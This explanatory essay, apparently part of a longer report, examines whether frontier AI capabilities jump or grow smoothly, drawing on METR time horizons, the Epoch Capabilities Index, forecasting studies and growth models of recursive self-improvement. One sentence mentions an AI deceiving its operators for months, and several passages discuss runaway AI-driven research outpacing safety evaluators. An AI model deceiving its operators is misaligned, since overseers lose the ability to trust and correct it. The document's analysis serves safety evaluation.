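In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied complete training runs of models in five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied from seed to seed. When a model learned the task, the probability it gave to the correct answer rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

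The jump probably happens because the model suddenly learns which earlier tokens to use (its attention pattern). When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns into the version of the model saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

Larger models learned more reliably in both studies, so luck should matter little for skills a model can easily learn. It matters most for skills that models are only just becoming able to learn, which are the ones evaluators want to catch. At that point, a new run of the same recipe could produce a dangerous ability that the first run lacked, and the first model's safety test would not apply to the second.

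### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Forecasts work much better once a skill has begun to show. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, but those smaller models already had the abilities to some degree. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) attempted the harder task of forecasting a skill while every available model still performs at about chance.

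Snell and colleagues' method relies on fine-tuning, which here means training a model further on examples of the task. A fine-tuned model starts to succeed at a smaller scale than an ordinary one, and more examples reduce that scale further. They measured how the scale changed as they reduced the number of examples, then extended the trend to a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt. Using models with 3 billion parameters, they predicted when models with 7 and 13 billion would begin to succeed on four standard tests.

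| Test | Greatest lead, in training computation | Lead at fourfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times | 13 months |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 3.9 times | 12 months |
| Judging grammar (CoLA) | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 times | 6 months |

Six months would be enough for a typical evaluation cycle if evaluators could trust the forecast. Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if it was within 0.1 nats, the unit in which they measure loss. For large models, even a small reduction in loss can require a much larger model. In another experiment, they predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 would begin to solve difficult programming problems at a loss about 0.15 nats below that of its largest version. They estimated that this would take 325 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. An error of 0.1 nats could therefore use up much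 of the warning time. They could not check the LLaMA 2 forecast because no version of that size existed. They also doubt that the method would work as well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

Other methods need some prior knowledge of the ability. If a skill appears at a certain training loss, developers can predict when they will reach that loss, but someone has to find the threshold first. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method called PassUntil, which can measure very low success rates in small models, revealing progress that an ordinary test would miss, but only if the models succeed at least occasionally. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that forecasts for particular tasks have generally been much noisier than forecasts of loss.

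Evaluators might also look for early signs inside the model. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when abilities would appear in individual training runs of small models by watching for a mechanism that each ability needs. A simple version of this method gave false alarms in all ten runs of a test in which the ability could not develop. A version that looked for a combination of signs gave no false alarms and perfectly predicted the order in which the runs would learn the ability. So far, though, the method works only for small models and for abilities whose mechanism researchers already understand, and nobody has identified such a mechanism for planning a cyberattack.

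Most available forecasts for agents extend trends in scores that are already above zero. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted a model's general rating from its release date, then its score on a particular test from that rating. When they tried this on past results for leading models, the predictions were typically off by about 10 percentage points. In February 2025 they forecast that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 66% of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges.

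The forecast was much too low. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, solved 89% of a subset of 35 challenges, according to *Section 3*, a web summary of an Anthropic report. Even if it had failed the other five, it would have scored 78%. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative, because it left out the gains from letting models use more computation while they work. This is only one result, but the forecast covered less than a year and a dangerous skill that was already visible.

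### One dangerous skill behind a smooth average

If the average score over 100 tasks rises by 5 points between two models, the new model may be slightly better at every task, or it may be perfect at five tasks the old model always failed and the same at the rest. An evaluator cannot tell from the average which of these happened, or whether one of the five tasks was dangerous. The average is more informative about skills that overlap with most of the tasks, as hacking does with programming.

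Evaluators can learn about a particular dangerous skill only by testing it. If they can score each step of a task and the model sometimes succeeds at each one, they can roughly forecast when it will complete the whole task. If the model always fails at one step, they can say little about when it will start to succeed, which might take only more training of the same model. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on that step would at least show whether the model is close to having the skill.

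None of this helps with a skill that nobody has thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues note that people can give a language model any text, so whole areas of ability may stay unknown until someone tries the right input. Their example is AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found they could get it to discuss almost anything.

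## Have overall measures of frontier AI jumped?

An average over many tasks is the best evidence on whether AI as a whole has kept to its past trend, though it can hide a sudden gain in one skill. People who argue about this mostly use two measures. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimates the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and Epoch AI, another research group, combines many benchmarks into one score. Both measures have risen faster since about 2024. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model several months ahead of the company's own trend.

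### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's summary of the same title and year reports that how long a task takes people strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. AI agents often have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together, so tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for agents too.

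Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. In one, a programmer has to match payments from different time zones and in different currencies without processing any twice. Human experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes, according to *The latest AI scaling graph*, a critique on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's blog.

METR typically has about four people attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's figure instead. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, a program scores the results, and staff check for cheating.

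Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person *t* minutes. A more capable agent has a higher *α*, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*) minutes. A made-up agent with *α* = 4.2 and *β* = 0.6 would do this well:

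| Time a person needs | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 92% |
| 32 minutes | 77% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours 32 minutes | 23% |

Its 50% time horizon is 2 hours and 8 minutes, while its 80% time horizon is only 26 minutes.

Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works for two hours. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so it does not have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

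### How the ECI puts benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark is useful only for models within a certain range of ability, because weaker models fail nearly everything on it and stronger ones pass nearly everything. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by linking many benchmarks. Suppose an old model took an easy test and a medium one, and a new model took the medium test and a hard one. Their scores on the medium test show how far apart the models are, and that gap can be used to work out how much harder the hard test is than the easy one.

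The statistical method is called item response theory, and examiners also use it to compare students who sat different exam papers. In a version that Epoch AI uses for maths questions, the chance of a correct answer depends on *a*(*θ* − *b*), where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. A computer looks for the values that best fit all the known results at once.

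The ECI's units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, but nobody can say how much a point means without looking at particular models. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a drawback of combining so many benchmarks, whereas METR's hours are easy to interpret but come from one set of tasks. The two measures have risen together, with a gain of about five ECI points for each doubling of the 80% time horizon, according to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Linear growth on the ECI therefore corresponds roughly to exponential growth in task length.

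### METR's trend and its revisions

METR has published several doubling times for the best model's 50% time horizon:

| Published | What the estimate covers | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Models since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | Models since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 | Models since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17 times |
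| November 2026 | Old and new tasks together | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The November figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that added much longer tasks.

METR changed the tasks as well as the period between these rows, so they do not form a simple series. In January 2026 it increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and measured 14 models again. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the trend steeper. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days, so some of the apparent speed-up came from the new tasks, which METR thinks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

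However, growth also accelerated on the old tasks alone, so a change of tasks can't easily explain the acceleration. On the old tasks, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024.

Corrections to METR's calculations have been small by comparison. METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake that had inflated recent horizons, which lowered them by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is about one month of progress.

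By the summer of 2025, companies had greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning, and several had trained models much bigger than GPT-4. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt looked for jumps that summer and found that progress had been somewhat faster than before, but with no very large jumps (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). This supports the idea that growth is continuous in inputs, although Greenblatt did not measure the inputs precisely.

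### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Fitting a line to a hand-picked stretch of data can easily show an acceleration that isn't there. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most careful attempt to avoid this. It examined four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several maths benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools.

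Epoch AI tried eight curves on each measure:

| Curve | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| One straight line | A constant rate of progress |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A possible step, and a possible change of rate |
| A line with at most one break, placed by the data | A change at some date, if the data support one |
| A line with a logarithmic term | Acceleration that gets weaker over time |
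| Quadratic | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | Acceleration whose strength the data determine |
| Exponential | A rate of progress that itself compounds |
| Hyperbolic | Progress that becomes infinite at a fixed date |

Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of thought before answering. The first came out in 2024.

A flexible curve can usually fit past data better than a simple one, even if it only fits noise. Epoch AI therefore judged each curve by how well it predicted results that were not used to fit it. It fitted the curve to the results up to some date, compared the curve's predictions with later results, then added one more result and repeated the process. It had decided beforehand to rely mainly on the average error over the six months after each cutoff date.

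The researchers also prepared the data in four ways, partly because companies now release models more often, which can look like faster progress. One version included only models that set a record, and another included only the main numbered releases. The researchers also left out some of the data to see whether a different curve would then fit best. The broad conclusions stayed the same.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. In terms of the four made-up series, this is a level shift followed by a slope change, which Grace often found in older technologies.

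A jump combined with faster growth is awkward for evaluators. In a made-up example, a score that had been rising by 10 points a year jumps by 5 and then rises by 25 a year. After two years it has gained 55 points instead of 20. Someone who noticed only the jump would have expected a gain of 25, which is 30 points too low.

Epoch AI found no acceleration in progress on WeirdML V2, which a single straight line predicted best. It suggests this is because companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks that allow so few attempts and no tools. But Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

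The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so progress in other skills may not have sped up as much.

The test also cannot distinguish a change in slope from the start of runaway growth. On any one measure, several other accelerating curves predicted about as well as the separate lines. Epoch AI also knew about reasoning models when it chose its candidates. The test shows that dividing the models this way describes the period well, but a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known where to put the break.

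### A measure that stood still, then leapt

In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss, meaning their prediction error before any training to reason or follow instructions. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. METR's time horizon rose from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours between the same two models. From GPT-5.3 onwards, the loss improved sharply too.

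So most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from what it did after pretraining, and above all from teaching models to reason. *Think Fast* (2026) supports this with a different method. It measured time horizons for models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and found a doubling time of 373 days, about twice METR's figure for fully equipped agents. The two trends were similar up to GPT-4. The comparison is rough, because *Think Fast* covered a wider range of subjects than METR.

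This is roughly what gradualists would predict. One source of progress stalled, another took over, and the combined trend had no large break. Evaluators who watched only the pretraining loss would have been badly misled, both during the years when it hardly moved and when it fell in 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes that fall mainly to long-term research and investment in computation. If pretraining and reasoning now improve together, the combined trend could become steeper again.

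The loss figures also have weaknesses. OpenAI admits that it tested the models on rather little data, and models can get different scores just because they split text into tokens differently.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The best candidate for a recent jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks, so these scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores. Anthropic's earlier models followed a nearly straight line on this measure, and Mythos Preview scored well above that line.

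How large the acceleration was depends on where one assumes that the line bends. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the report it published alongside the model, tries several places, including these:

| Where the line bends | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

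Both rows describe the same model with the same score. Placing the bend later means dividing the gain by a shorter time, so the new rate looks higher. With the bend at Opus 4.6, the new rate covers only two months and depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

On Anthropic's chart, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February and Mythos Preview scored about 161 in April. At the old rate, that 8-point gain would have taken about six months instead of two, so Mythos Preview came roughly four months ahead of the trend.

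A four-month jump is far below AI Impacts' ten-year standard. It matters more to an evaluator whose cycle takes three months, because the company gained more than a full cycle's worth of extra progress in one release. Such a jump can bring new abilities, as when Mythos Preview became the first model to take over AISI's simulated network.

One model is not enough to establish a lasting change in the rate of progress. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a slope change but said it did not know whether later models would continue it. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was back on the old trend. This is only weak evidence against a lasting change, because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview and so did not extend the frontier. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos Preview and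 an otherwise unchanged rate, but Anthropic's unreleased models are not.

Anthropic says the gains it could identify came from human research, without much help from AI. It interviewed the people responsible but kept the details secret because they would be useful to competitors. In the system card, it calls this evidence "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly". If the account is right, Mythos Preview is a mild example of a missing ingredient, in which a discovery by a few people moved the best model ahead by several months.

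The jump may also be smaller than it appears in Anthropic's chart, because a company can end up optimizing for the benchmarks it uses internally. Naam had Claude Opus convert Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale and got a less impressive result. But the conversion is unreliable, because it gave at least one older model a score that doesn't match the public figure. METR's measure couldn't settle the question either, because Mythos Preview was near the top of the range its tasks could measure at the time.

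### Unrealistic tasks and uncertain human times

Critics of METR's chart complain most often that its tasks are too tidy. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences between the tasks and real work that METR had already acknowledged. In the benchmark, a program scores every task, no other agents interfere, resources are rarely scarce, and few mistakes have serious consequences. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

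METR agrees with much of this. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. It also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels. If messy work is always ten times as hard for AI as tidy work, the time horizon will be ten times too long, but the doubling time will still be right.

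The gap may not be constant, however. METR's November update added some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to use on such tasks, so progress on them could well be slower.

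Tidy tasks are less of a problem for some safety tests. Breaking into a computer has a clear result, much as METR's tasks do, but running a disinformation campaign for a year does not.

Witkin complains that METR takes its human times from a small and biased sample of people. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January 2026 set. *How to game the METR plot* adds that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. The tasks' topics were public, so a company could train a model for them, even by accident.

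ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much the human times matter. METR treats each one as exact, although it may come from a few attempts or a guess. The reanalysis varied the times within plausible limits and also took account of people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out:

- No variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.
- Including failed human attempts raised individual time horizons by 28% to 47%.
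- If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or unusually slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time doesn't change, because an error that affects every task equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the November rate. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and AI would have improved faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

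METR's chart is better evidence about the trend than about any one model. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that interval covers 13 months of progress, so a model could be half a year ahead of the trend without anyone being able to tell from its score. Lee (2026) likewise concluded in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could have been real or a statistical artifact.

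### The 50% standard

Critics also object to the 50% standard, because an employee who failed half the time would not keep the job for long. The choice of standard makes a large difference. In its first results for Claude Opus 4.5, METR reported a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

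METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. It would also like to report a 99% horizon, but measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

Part of this similarity comes from the method, because a curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot fit an agent's results on short and long tasks separately. METR (2026) acknowledges that the 80% horizon is therefore not an independent estimate, and that it can even fall when an agent improves on very long tasks. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the published 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because METR's curve does not account for how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. The paper treats this as another error in the level of the horizons, which would change forecasts by no more than about a year.

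The success rate that matters for safety testing depends on the danger. A criminal who can try again after each failure may need only a model that succeeds one time in ten. An AI would need to be far more reliable than 80% to deceive its operators for months.

### What a doubling is worth

Some doublings are easier than others, although the chart gives them all the same height. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose about as METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

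This could make a jump appear where there was none, since a slightly better model might cross the whole flat stretch at once. But it does not explain the recent acceleration. By Lee's figures, the best horizon rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, doubling about every six months. It then rose to 12 hours by February 2026, doubling about every three and a half months. The flat stretch came during the slower period, so if Nguyen and Fithian are right, the later acceleration was probably larger than the chart suggests.

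*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the more basic objection that no scale of AI ability has equal steps, in the way that one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. If so, we can say how far a model moved on a particular scale, but there is no fact about whether it was a big leap overall. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical puzzles, and it likewise treats time horizons as summaries of one benchmark.

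Measuring jumps in months avoids some of this trouble. We can say that Mythos Preview was four months early if we know the old trend on the same scale, even if the scale's steps aren't equal. A different scale could still give a different number of months, so it matters that Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures.

### Slower progress in real work

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often their agents succeed at their staff's own work. Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents complete tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% success, and Google's complete tasks of about 9 minutes at the same rate. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR's time horizons are 33 and 41 times as long.

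Some of this gap is unsurprising, because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well might be up to ten times as fast. Even a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 18 months at the November rate, as long as the gap stays the same. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

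Longer tasks give a different impression. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports these estimated success rates for its agents:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. Applying METR's kind of curve to these four numbers gives between one and a half and three doublings in seven months, consistent with METR's recent trend. The estimate is rough, and the mix of tasks may have changed.

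Both findings could be true if agents are getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones. That would undermine METR's claim that its trend is about the same at every level of reliability. Slower gains in reliability would not reassure evaluators much, since many kinds of misuse require an agent to succeed only occasionally.

### Forecasts that proved too low

If growth is smooth, forecasters should be able to predict it. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. By 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered this forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from a best of about 5 hours when Cotra made the forecast. That estimate was noisy, and Cotra gave more weight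 to the fact that the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours.

Cotra underestimated the rate of growth. Starting from 5 hours in November 2025, doubling every seven months gives about 18 hours at the end of 2026, while doubling every 3.6 months gives about 60. Growth is smooth at either rate. Cotra raised the forecast slightly because growth might have sped up, but not by enough. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for hacking tasks was also too low.

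Others expected the faster growth to end soon. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer increase their spending on reinforcement learning so quickly. In November, METR's trend was still tenfold a year.

Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that the best horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but METR's estimate for GPT-5 that month was a little over two hours. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a detailed forecast of a fast takeoff published in 2025, predicted that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months. Naam estimates that such tasks are more than 100 times as long as those agents manage in real work at OpenAI and Google. However, *AI 2027* was forecasting task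 lengths on METR's scale and had warned that real work might be quite different.

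## Could AI that improves AI turn steady growth into a runaway?

Growth in AI has sped up since about 2024, but people still direct most of the research. If AI systems took over that work, each improvement in AI would also improve the researchers who make the next one. The British statistician I. J. Good described this feedback loop in 1965, in a passage that Ord (2026) quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

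AI that improves AI would turn steady growth into a runaway only if each improvement helped enough with the next. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff sketched a case in which it does. Suppose chips double in speed in two years, and AI systems running on those chips do all the research needed to speed them up again. These AI researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If this continues, the chips are infinitely fast after four years. But as Ord notes, chip research has needed more and more labour to keep up its pace, so researchers who think twice as fast may not halve the time to the next doubling.

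The central question of Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, is how large the return is when a mind uses its thinking to improve minds. Economists could already model this problem using Charles Jones's 1995 model of research, in which ideas get harder to find. Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research group in Oxford, have applied versions of this model to AI since 2025.

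### The growth model

Let *A* be the quality of AI software, for example how much work it gets out of a given amount of computation. Let *L* be the amount of research labour. The model says that software improves at this rate:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* *A*^(1 − *β*) *L*^*λ*

Here *c* is a constant, *β* measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and *λ* measures how much extra labour helps. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

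growth rate = *c* *L*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

As software gets better, the bottom of this fraction grows, so a fixed number of researchers improves the software by a smaller and smaller percentage. Growth has continued partly because the number of human researchers rises every year.

Once AI does all the research, labour grows with the software. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *L* is proportional to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *L*, and adjusting the constant, gives:

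growth rate = *c* *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

Each doubling of software quality now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(*λ* − *β*). What happens next depends on whether *λ* or *β* is larger, which researchers usually express as the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β*:

- If *r* is above 1, the extra labour outweighs the extra difficulty, and each doubling takes less time than the one before.
- If *r* is exactly 1, the two cancel out. Every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth.
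- If *r* is below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer.

Full automation therefore does not guarantee an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this point against Good.

Human history provides an example of *r* above 1. More people meant more farmers, but also more people to invent better ways of farming. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) reports that the world's population, about 200 million in the first century, took 1,100 years to double, and that the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended such a curve and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026, but population growth began to slow within a decade.

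### A runaway that takes 20 months

In this example, *β* = 1 and *r* = 1.5, so *λ* is also 1.5, and the first doubling takes six months. Each later doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. The right-hand column shows how much software improves during a three-month evaluation cycle that starts at the same time as the doubling.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Month it ends | Growth during an evaluation cycle |
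|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 months | 6.0 | 1.4 times |
| 2nd | 4.2 months | 10.2 | 1.6 times |
| 3rd | 3.0 months | 13.2 | 2.0 times |
| 4th | 2.1 months | 15.4 | 2.9 times |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 16.9 | 5.8 times |
| 6th | 1.1 months | 17.9 | 34 times |

The model has infinitely many doublings, but together they take only about 20 months. A whole doubling first fits within one evaluation cycle just after month 10, halfway to that limit. Evaluators who start a cycle after about month 17.5 cannot finish it before the model reaches infinity.

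Growth in this example is continuous right up to the limit, but anyone who didn't know the equation would struggle to see the runaway coming. When the third doubling begins, the software is 4 times as good as at the start, compared with 3.3 times if it had kept doubling every six months. Measurement error could easily hide that difference.

Even an obvious acceleration would not prove that growth was on course to become infinite by some date. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. That pattern could continue forever, and the measure would still be finite on every date.

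Two cases with the same *r* can also accelerate at different speeds. If *β* is 0.5 and *λ* is 0.75, *r* is still 1.5, but each doubling takes 84% as long as the one before, and the whole series takes about 38 months instead of 20. Estimating how long evaluators have therefore requires separate estimates of *λ* and *β*.

### What past research says about *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If a field's total research effort doubles every three years and its software efficiency doubles every two, efficiency doubles 1.5 times for each doubling of effort, so *r* is 1.5. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this the conventional way to infer from history whether AI research would lead to explosive growth.

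Davidson and colleagues at Forethought cite these estimates by Epoch AI:

| Software | Estimated *r* |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, used to allocate limited resources | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |

These figures cover efficiency alone, but AI software also gains abilities that no earlier version had. Davidson and Thomas Houlden adjusted upward for these new abilities and downward for limited computation, and estimated 1.2 for AI software, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Daniel Eth and Davidson suggested 0.5 to 2. The Forethought team estimates a chance of about 50% that software improvements alone could keep progress accelerating.

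Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made newer estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central figures lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, so only the interval for language models lies wholly above 1. They warn that their measures of research effort and progress are very imperfect. For instance, they counted only people who had published in a field as its researchers, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields.

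In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) worked out what the central estimates would mean. The paper's 22 contributors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Ho and Whitfill's estimates average *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. Software improvements alone now double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If AI took over all the research, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

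If the same series continued, it would reach infinity less than two months later. Chan and colleagues do not expect that, and say *r* must eventually fall below 1. Their result depends on *r* staying high for nine doublings, which is a 512-fold improvement.

The average *λ* of 1.40 is also suspicious, because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6, whereas economists normally expect the rate to less than double. One likely reason is that computation was growing rapidly in the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers came from more chips. Chan and colleagues agree that this could make *r* too high. Other errors could make it too low, since most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after initial training.

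Davidson and Houlden's forecast is more cautious than the 17-month calculation. They gave about a 60% chance that AI doing its own software research would fit more than three years of progress, at recent rates, into less than one year. They gave about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into the same time.

Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate how much a better model helps with research now. In their model, progress starts to sustain its own acceleration once each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, gains of 15% would make research four times as productive, compared with 2.4 times for gains of 9%. They think the effect has been getting stronger, so AI could cross the threshold soon, but they stress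 that both the data and their model are very uncertain.

AI could also speed up its own progress by designing better chips and running the factories that make them. Davidson and colleagues think these feedback loops are more likely to accelerate than the software loop, with chances of about 65% for chip design and 80% for chip production. With all three operating together, they put the chance at about 90%, provided people don't deliberately slow progress. But a new chip can take years to make, while a company can use better software almost at once. The software loop is therefore the most likely to outrun evaluators if it accelerates, although by these estimates it is the least likely of the three to do so.

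### Too many researchers for the chips

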